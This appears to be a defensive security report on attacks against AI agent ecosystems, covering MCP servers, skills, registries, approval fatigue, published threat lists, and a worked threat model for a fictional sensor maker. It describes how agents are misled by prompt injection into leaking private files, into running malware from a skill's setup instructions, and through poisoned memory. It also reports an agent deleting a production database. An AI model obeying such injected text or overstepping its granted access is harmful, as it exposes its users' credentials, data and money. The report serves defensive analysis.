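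Declaring tools a skill doesn't need can be more dangerous than omitting tools it uses, because declaring a tool removes its confirmation prompts. Omitting a tool misleads the reviewer but leaves those prompts in place. The format has no way to declare access to credentials, which a reviewer would particularly want to know about.

Authors declared tools more often on ClawHub (17.7% of listings) than on skillsmp (9.9%), but 88% of ClawHub's declarations understated the skill's capabilities, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

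Pandey and colleagues' company, Metano Labs, built the scanner that produced these figures, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. But the low share of listings with any declaration is a simple count that doesn't depend on the scanner's classifications.

The researchers propose that a marketplace or independent assessor write a profile of each skill's capabilities and sign it for one exact version of the skill. They did not build or test such a system. Even an accurate profile would only help people choose limits, which the host or operating system would have to enforce.

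### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

A container can restrict a local MCP server to particular folders, so a weather server cannot read the user's SSH keys. The company can also let the server connect only to the weather service. If malware then got into the server, it would have few files to steal and no direct way to send them to the attacker.

ToolHive runs servers in containers and can restrict their connections. Stacklok says isolation was effective against the September 2025 attack, but its article gives no measurements and promotes the company's own product.

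The sandbox has to contain whatever carries out the harmful action. In the Paperclip campaign, a skill contained instructions for the agent to download and run a program. A container around an MCP server would not have restricted that program if the agent ran outside the container.

Limits on connections also fail when the attacker uses a permitted service. The postmark-mcp package stole emails by adding an extra recipient to messages it sent through Postmark, which it had to contact to do its job. A control outside the server could have caught this only by comparing the final email with the one the user approved.

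### Short-lived credentials

Credentials that expire quickly and allow few actions, such as the delegated tokens described earlier, are less useful to a thief. But malware that stays on the machine can steal the next token, so short expiry times work best with a sandbox.

MCP had no standard authentication until March 2025 and still leaves it optional. Errico and colleagues cite research by Knostic, a security company, that found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without authentication. Better tokens can't protect these servers because they don't require any token.

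### Human approval

A person asked to approve an agent's actions can sometimes recognise a harmful one that an automatic rule would allow, such as sending a confidential file to an unfamiliar supplier. But people get used to approval prompts, as NIST warned. Pandey and colleagues cite evidence of this from other software, though they did not measure it in people who use agents. They conclude that repeated installation warnings are unlikely to be enough on their own.

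Version checks could make this problem worse. A user with 20 MCP servers that each change their tool definitions twice a month would receive 480 approval requests a year, and she would have to spot any malicious request among them.

The host could reduce the number of approval requests by asking only about consequential changes or actions, such as new permissions, payments and messages to new recipients. It should display the actual change or the full recipient address instead of a short summary. In a company, a security team could review each new definition once so that hundreds of employees don't each have to.

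### Takedown and clean-up

When someone discovers a malicious server, the official registry can mark its entry as deleted. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* explains that the entry usually stays readable and that other marketplaces "may then remove" their copies. The policy advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry removes malware, spam and broken servers but leaves up servers that merely have security flaws.

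Deleting a registry entry doesn't delete the package, because the registry doesn't hold the software. Anyone who finds malware should therefore report it to both the registry and the package store, such as npm. Neither removal stops a copy that is already running, as the postmark-mcp case showed.

Pinning can make clean-up harder, because it keeps a user on the approved version even if that version turns out to be malicious. The host therefore needs to check a list of revoked versions before starting a tool. If it can't reach the list, it must either block a possibly essential tool or risk running a malicious one. ETDI's optional OAuth system would let an identity provider withdraw a tool's credential, but this would work only if clients checked for the withdrawal.

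A company also needs a record of which listings, versions and hashes are on each machine, so that it can search for a malicious file even if someone has renamed it. After the September 2025 attack, Stacklok advised users to clear npm's cache and restart their MCP clients.

Even deleting every copy of a malicious package may not be enough, because it may have installed other malware that remains. OSV's *MAL 2026 6981* (2026), an advisory in an open database of software threats, covers a malicious npm package called paperclip-adapter-helpers. The name resembles those in the Paperclip campaign, but the advisory doesn't link it to the same attacker. The advisory recommends treating any computer that had the package as fully compromised and replacing all its keys from a different computer, since new keys created on the same one could be stolen too.

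### Which attacks existing defences cover

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) examines where defenders should stop 49 kinds of attack on MCP systems. It divides the system into six layers: the model, the host, the client software, the server, the network connection, and the registry with its supply chain. For each attack, it assigns a primary layer, which has the first realistic chance to prevent the attack, and a secondary layer to limit the damage if that fails. For a rug pull, the primary layer is the registry, but it can examine only what the publisher submits. The secondary layer is the host because it can observe the tool when its behaviour changes.

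The researchers then assessed which attacks 13 existing defences could address. They judged that 11 covered tool poisoning, but only one covered interception of the connection between client and server. None covered attacks that redirect an agent's sequence of steps, and at most one covered promotional or deceptive metadata. Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that developers have concentrated on tools because they are easy to inspect, and have neglected other parts of the system.

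"Covered" here means that a defence could reasonably detect, block or limit an attack, but the researchers did not test whether it would. The 11 defences against tool poisoning therefore do not show that the problem is nearly solved.

The study's summary percentages are also unreliable. They show ToolHive covering every registry attack, but the attack-by-attack comparison doesn't list it as covering tool poisoning, which is one of them. The study describes the registry layer as relatively well protected in one place and underdefended in another. The comparison also has no separate entry for rug pulls, so a company can't use it to tell which of the 13 defences would protect it when an approved tool turns malicious.

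## A threat model worked through for one company

A company that wants to protect its agents can start with a published list of threats and work out which apply to it. Four lists are directly relevant to agent ecosystems. They differ in how their threats were chosen, and only one rates each threat for likelihood and impact.

### Four published threat lists

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, add that an expert board reviewed the list, with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. They call the ten risks "not theoretical" and name a case for six of them, such as a coding agent from the company Replit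 that deleted a production database. They name no case for the other four, which include insecure communication between agents. OWASP selected the ten risks as the most critical and links them to a separate standard for scoring severity.

OWASP's entry on the agentic supply chain covers malicious listings. Snyk's *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities* also includes agent cards, registries, update channels, models and datasets in this category. The security newsletter writer disesdi objects that all this is hard to call a single threat, and a category this broad gives a company little help in choosing a control. Three OWASP entries each cover part of impersonation. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copied descriptor and then receives other agents' messages.

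*MCP-38* is much more specific. Its researchers went through the parts of MCP and asked what an attacker could control at each point. They compared the results with existing lists and kept a threat only if they had evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in real use. They grouped the remaining 38 by the kind of fix each needs, without ranking them. They may have applied the evidence test less strictly in practice, since the entry on approval fatigue gives only the OWASP list as its main source.

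*MCP-38* also lists the threat of wording a tool's metadata so that models prefer that tool. The paper says this threat has no OWASP equivalent, although its own comparison places it under two of OWASP's agentic entries. None of the five security tools examined in the paper covers it. The paper says the five together cover no more than 18 of the 38 threats, but its table lists only ten different threats.

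Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, collected attacks from 12 papers on MCP security and four wider surveys, and merged them into a list of 23. They don't rank the attacks either. Their main contribution is defining security as properties that software can check. Tool integrity, for instance, requires a tool's definition to be the same at every call as it was when the user approved it. A host can check this with a stored hash but, like ETDI, the check misses changes to the server's code that leave the definition the same.

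Acharya and Gupta calculate that no existing defence covers more than 34% of the 23 attacks and that their own design would cover 91%. They have not built the design, so the 91% is the share of attacks it is meant to address.

Only Anbiaee and colleagues rate every threat. They score the likelihood and impact of 12 weaknesses in each of four protocols from 1 to 3, then multiply the two scores. A product of 6 or 9 means high risk. Most of the ratings for MCP are high, and most of those for A2A are medium. The scores are expert judgements based on the protocols' designs, because the researchers considered public deployments too limited to supply incident data. They also based some of the A2A scores on the assumption that agent cards can't be signed, which is no longer true. The study gives little guidance on where to start, since it calls the set-up stage "the most impactful" and the update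 stage "the most crucial".

The same researchers tested what happens when a genuine and a malicious MCP server offer a payment tool with the same name. When their client always took the first match, the attacker received all 100 calls if its server came first and none if it came second. When the attacker copied the genuine tool's metadata and the client broke ties at random, the attacker received 52 of 100 calls. The results confirm that MCP doesn't tie a tool to its provider. But they follow almost directly from the selection rules, so they can't show how often real hosts call the wrong tool.

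| List | Threats | Ranking | Registries | Impersonated agents | Manipulated markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | 10 | Chosen as most critical | One broad entry | Parts of three entries | No entry |
| *MCP-38* | 38 | None | Separate entries for lookalikes, rug pulls and supply chain | Detailed on servers, brief on agents | One entry, on tool selection |
| Acharya and Gupta | 23 | None | Entries for compromised dependencies and abandoned names | Mainly servers | No entry |
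| Anbiaee and colleagues | 12 | Likelihood × impact, by expert judgement | Rates registration, naming and updates | Compares identity checks in four protocols | Mentions inflated claims but doesn't rate them |

For a company whose developers install MCP servers, *MCP-38* is the most useful checklist. *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, by Huang, Sheriff and colleagues, covers skills separately and gives each risk a severity label. None of the lists has an entry for a real supplier who wins an order with misleading offers, so a company with a purchasing agent has to build that part of its threat model from the market experiments.

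### The company and what it could lose

Tarn Instruments is a fictional company that makes laboratory sensors. Each of its forty developers uses a coding agent, which works through the developer's own accounts and runs skills and MCP servers from public registries. A purchasing agent finds suppliers' agents through their agent cards, asks for quotes, and places orders of up to $5,000.

Tarn's assets, starting with the most serious to lose, are:

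- The token for publishing firmware, the software inside the sensors. Two developers hold it, and a thief could use it to send malware to every customer.
- The developers' cloud and SSH keys.
- Source code and unreleased designs.
- The money that the purchasing agent can spend.
- Suppliers' quotes, which their competitors would like to see.

On the developers' side, the first trust boundary is between the registry and the laptop. A publisher's files cross it at installation and at each update, and Tarn should check them each time. The second is between the server's text and the model, which reads descriptions and results that strangers wrote. The third is between the model and the host, which can refuse a call the model requests. The last is between the laptop and Tarn's code store and cloud accounts, where anyone using the developer's credentials has the same access she does.

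The purchasing agent has two boundaries of its own. It receives cards, quotes and messages from suppliers' agents, and sends orders to the payment system. Tarn controls the payment system's rules, so it can enforce a limit there even if a supplier has misled the agent.

The threat model assumes that the laptops are clean at the start, that Tarn's staff are honest, and that the makers of its hosts and AI models are not attacking it. It also assumes that Tarn runs all its MCP servers itself. If Tarn started using hosted servers, it would need to add an intruder in the hosting platform to the threat model, as the Smithery case showed. It would also need separate limits on what agents can delete, because an agent can do damage without an attacker, as Replit's did.

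### Six attack paths

1. False prerequisite: a false publisher uploads a skill for programming a popular chip. A developer's agent installs it and follows the setup instructions, which download a credential stealer. The stealer finds the publishing token, and the attacker sends malware to Tarn's customers.
2. Hostile update: developers have used an MCP server for their issue tracker (a shared list of bugs and tasks) for months. Its publisher, or someone who has hijacked the publisher's account, releases a version that steals tokens. Hosts that fetch the latest version run it without asking.
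3. Inflated ranking: a seller adds thousands of false downloads to a code-review skill. A developer asks her agent to find such a skill, and it picks the top result. The skill reviews her code properly but also sends a copy to the seller.
4. Two-tool leak: a documentation server returns a page that contains hidden instructions. The model uses the host's file tool to read an unreleased design, then posts it in a public project through the issue tracker.
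5. Cloned supplier: an attacker copies the agent card of Tarn's usual chip supplier, changes the address and submits it to a directory. The purchasing agent accepts the card, places an order and pays the attacker.
6. Slanted offer: a real supplier's agent replies first and falsely claims that a competitor's parts are faulty. The purchasing agent accepts the offer without comparing it, and Tarn overpays.

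The table grades the evidence for each path. "Incident" means attackers have used the method against real users. "Live demonstration" means researchers have used it on real users or a working public service, and "laboratory test" means they have used it in a set-up they fully controlled. "Argument only" means someone has explained how the attack could work but has not shown the complete path.

| Path | Weakness used | Evidence | First control that breaks the path | Risk that remains |
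|---|---|---|---|---|
| False prerequisite | The registry doesn't review listings, and the agent follows setup instructions | Incident (ClawHavoc) | Agents install only from Tarn's approved list | A reviewer approves a well-disguised skill |
| Hostile update | The host runs new versions without approval | Incident (postmark-mcp) | Pin exact versions, including dependencies | The approved version was already harmful |
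| Inflated ranking | The agent treats downloads as a sign of quality | Live demonstration (Silverfort) | Agents install only from Tarn's approved list | Tarn's reviewers trust popular listings too |
| Two-tool leak | The model obeys text in a result, and the host checks each call alone | Laboratory test (Shaikh and Montaruli) | The host blocks outside messages once the agent has read private files | Data leaves through a service that Tarn has exempted |
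| Cloned supplier | The client trusts the address in the card | Argument only | Ordinary code compares the card's domain with the supplier's contract | An intruder controls the real supplier's agent |
| Slanted offer | The agent favours early offers and believes sellers' claims | Laboratory test (simulated markets) | Ordinary code holds all quotes until a deadline and compares them | Every quote is too high, or the parts are poor |

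The fourth column gives the earliest realistic place to stop each attack, as the primary layer does in MCP-DPT. The approved list blocks two of the paths. It also blocks the hostile update if it names exact versions and the hosts enforce them. Tarn should therefore introduce the list first, although it doesn't protect the purchasing agent.

The grades reflect how strong the evidence is that an attack works, not how likely it is to happen to Tarn. The cloned supplier has the weakest evidence, but one success could cost Tarn a $5,000 payment. Checking a domain against a short list of suppliers takes little effort, so Tarn should do it without waiting for an incident.

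The inflated ranking may deserve a higher grade. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, five of a major registry's seven most downloaded skills were malware at the height of one campaign. The group doesn't explain how the malicious skills reached the top, so fake downloads are only one possible cause.

Tarn could also have a person approve each new supplier or change of bank details. Sotiropoulos describes how this can fail when an attacker plants false information in an assistant's memory. The assistant tells a finance employee that a fraudulent payment has met all policy requirements, and the employee approves it. The approval screen should therefore take the bank details from Tarn's own records and leave out the agent's claim to have checked them.

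### How many agents one hostile update reaches

Tarn can estimate the reach of the hostile update with a simple formula:

agents exposed = agents that installed the listing × share that update automatically × share that run it before detection

Suppose that 30 of the forty developers' agents have the issue-tracker server and that 80% of these update automatically. That leaves 24 agents that could receive the malicious version. Suppose also that the malicious code runs only when an agent calls the server, that each agent has a 20% chance of doing so on any working day, and that the agents behave independently. The share that run the code within d working days is then:

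share = 1 − 0.8^d

After five days, this is 67%, so about 16 of the 24 agents have run the malicious code.

Time to detection is the most uncertain number. In the Paperclip campaign, it ranged from under two hours for a package on PyPI to 22 days (15 working days) for the skills. The last column gives the chance that the attacker reaches at least one of the two developers who hold the publishing token, assuming both have installed the server.

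| Time to detection | Share that run it | Agents exposed | Chance of reaching a token holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5% | 1 | 8% |
| 1 working day | 20% | 5 | 29% |
| 5 working days | 67% | 16 | 79% |
| 15 working days | 96% | 23 | 95% |

The last column matters more to Tarn than the number of agents. An attacker who reaches five laptops may get little of value, or the token that gives access to every customer's sensors. Tarn could reduce this risk by moving the token to a build machine that runs no public skills or servers.

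Tarn has little influence over how quickly someone detects a malicious release, but it can decide how its agents update. If pinning cuts the share of agents that update automatically from 80% to 5%, a release that goes undetected for 15 working days reaches between one and two agents instead of 23. The chance that it reaches a token holder falls from 95% to 9%.

The 20% daily chance is also a guess, and it would be far too low for some attacks. Many local servers start when the host does. If the malicious code runs at start-up, all 24 agents could be exposed on the first morning, and even detecting it by that evening would be too late.

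### Mistake one: treating a clean scan as proof of safety

Suppose Tarn scans every listing before approving it. Assume that 1% of listings are malicious and that the scanner catches 74% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones, as SkillLite did on skills from public registries. The share of clean results that are wrong is:

(0.01 × 0.26) / (0.01 × 0.26 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.28%

The scan has reduced the risk from one listing by almost three-quarters, but Tarn's developers want many listings. If they install 300 that have all passed, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.9972^300, or about 56%. A scanner that caught 97% of malicious listings and wrongly flagged 2% of safe ones would reduce this to about 9%. If only 0.1% of the registry's listings were malicious, the original scanner would reduce it to about 8%. These figures treat the listings as independent, and several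 copies from one attacker would change them.

The calculation also covers only what the scanner could check on the day of the scan. AIR's skill passed every scanner because the harmful page behind its link didn't exist yet. Tarn should record each result with its date, the exact version, and whether the scan included linked pages and dependencies. A reviewer who sees "version 1.4, scanned in March, links not checked" is less likely to treat the listing as safe in September.

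### Mistake two: modelling each tool alone

Tools that are harmless alone can leak private files together, as with the mail server and file reader described earlier. A reviewer at Tarn who assessed tools one at a time would probably approve all three tools involved in the leak, because the documentation server only fetches public pages, the file tool can't send anything, and the issue tracker posts only what the agent gives it.

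Both tools can come from the same publisher, since one GitHub server can supply the tool that reads a malicious file and the tool that leaks the data. *MCP-38* describes an attack in which a malicious file in a public GitHub project led an assistant to use the developer's own access to take data from private projects. *MCP-38* treats this as a confirmed attack in real use, but its summary identifies no victim, so this report keeps the two-tool leak at its laboratory grade.

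Limiting permissions won't necessarily prevent such a leak. Sotiropoulos warns of harmful sequences in which every step stays "in policy". Acharya and Gupta propose a rule called privilege boundedness, under which an agent's permissions can't exceed what the company has granted it and what its active tools declare. They claim the rule stops attacks that chain tools together. But if Tarn has granted the agent both file reading and posting, and both tools declare what they do, the leak doesn't break the rule.

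Their data confinement rule works better because it follows the data. The host labels the design file private and the public project public, and blocks anything private from going there without explicit permission. But a model can summarise or reword the file, and Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that nobody has a practical way to trace information through a model in detail. The host can avoid this problem by treating as private everything the agent writes after reading a private file.

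They also suggest a table that allows, denies or records each sequence of two tools. With 30 tools, Tarn would have to decide on 870 ordered pairs. It would be easier to sort the tools into three groups: those that read private data, those that bring in text from strangers, and those that send data out. Tarn could then forbid any session from using tools in all three. A developer who wanted to read a private design, look something up in public documentation and post a bug report would need at least two sessions. This is inconvenient, and she could still copy the wrong text from one session to the other.

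The purchasing agent combines all three abilities in its normal work, since it knows one supplier's quote while it reads and answers another's messages. Tarn can't forbid that combination without giving up the agent, but it can give each supplier a separate session and keep the quotes in ordinary software that compares them after the deadline. An agent talking to one supplier then has no other supplier's price to reveal.
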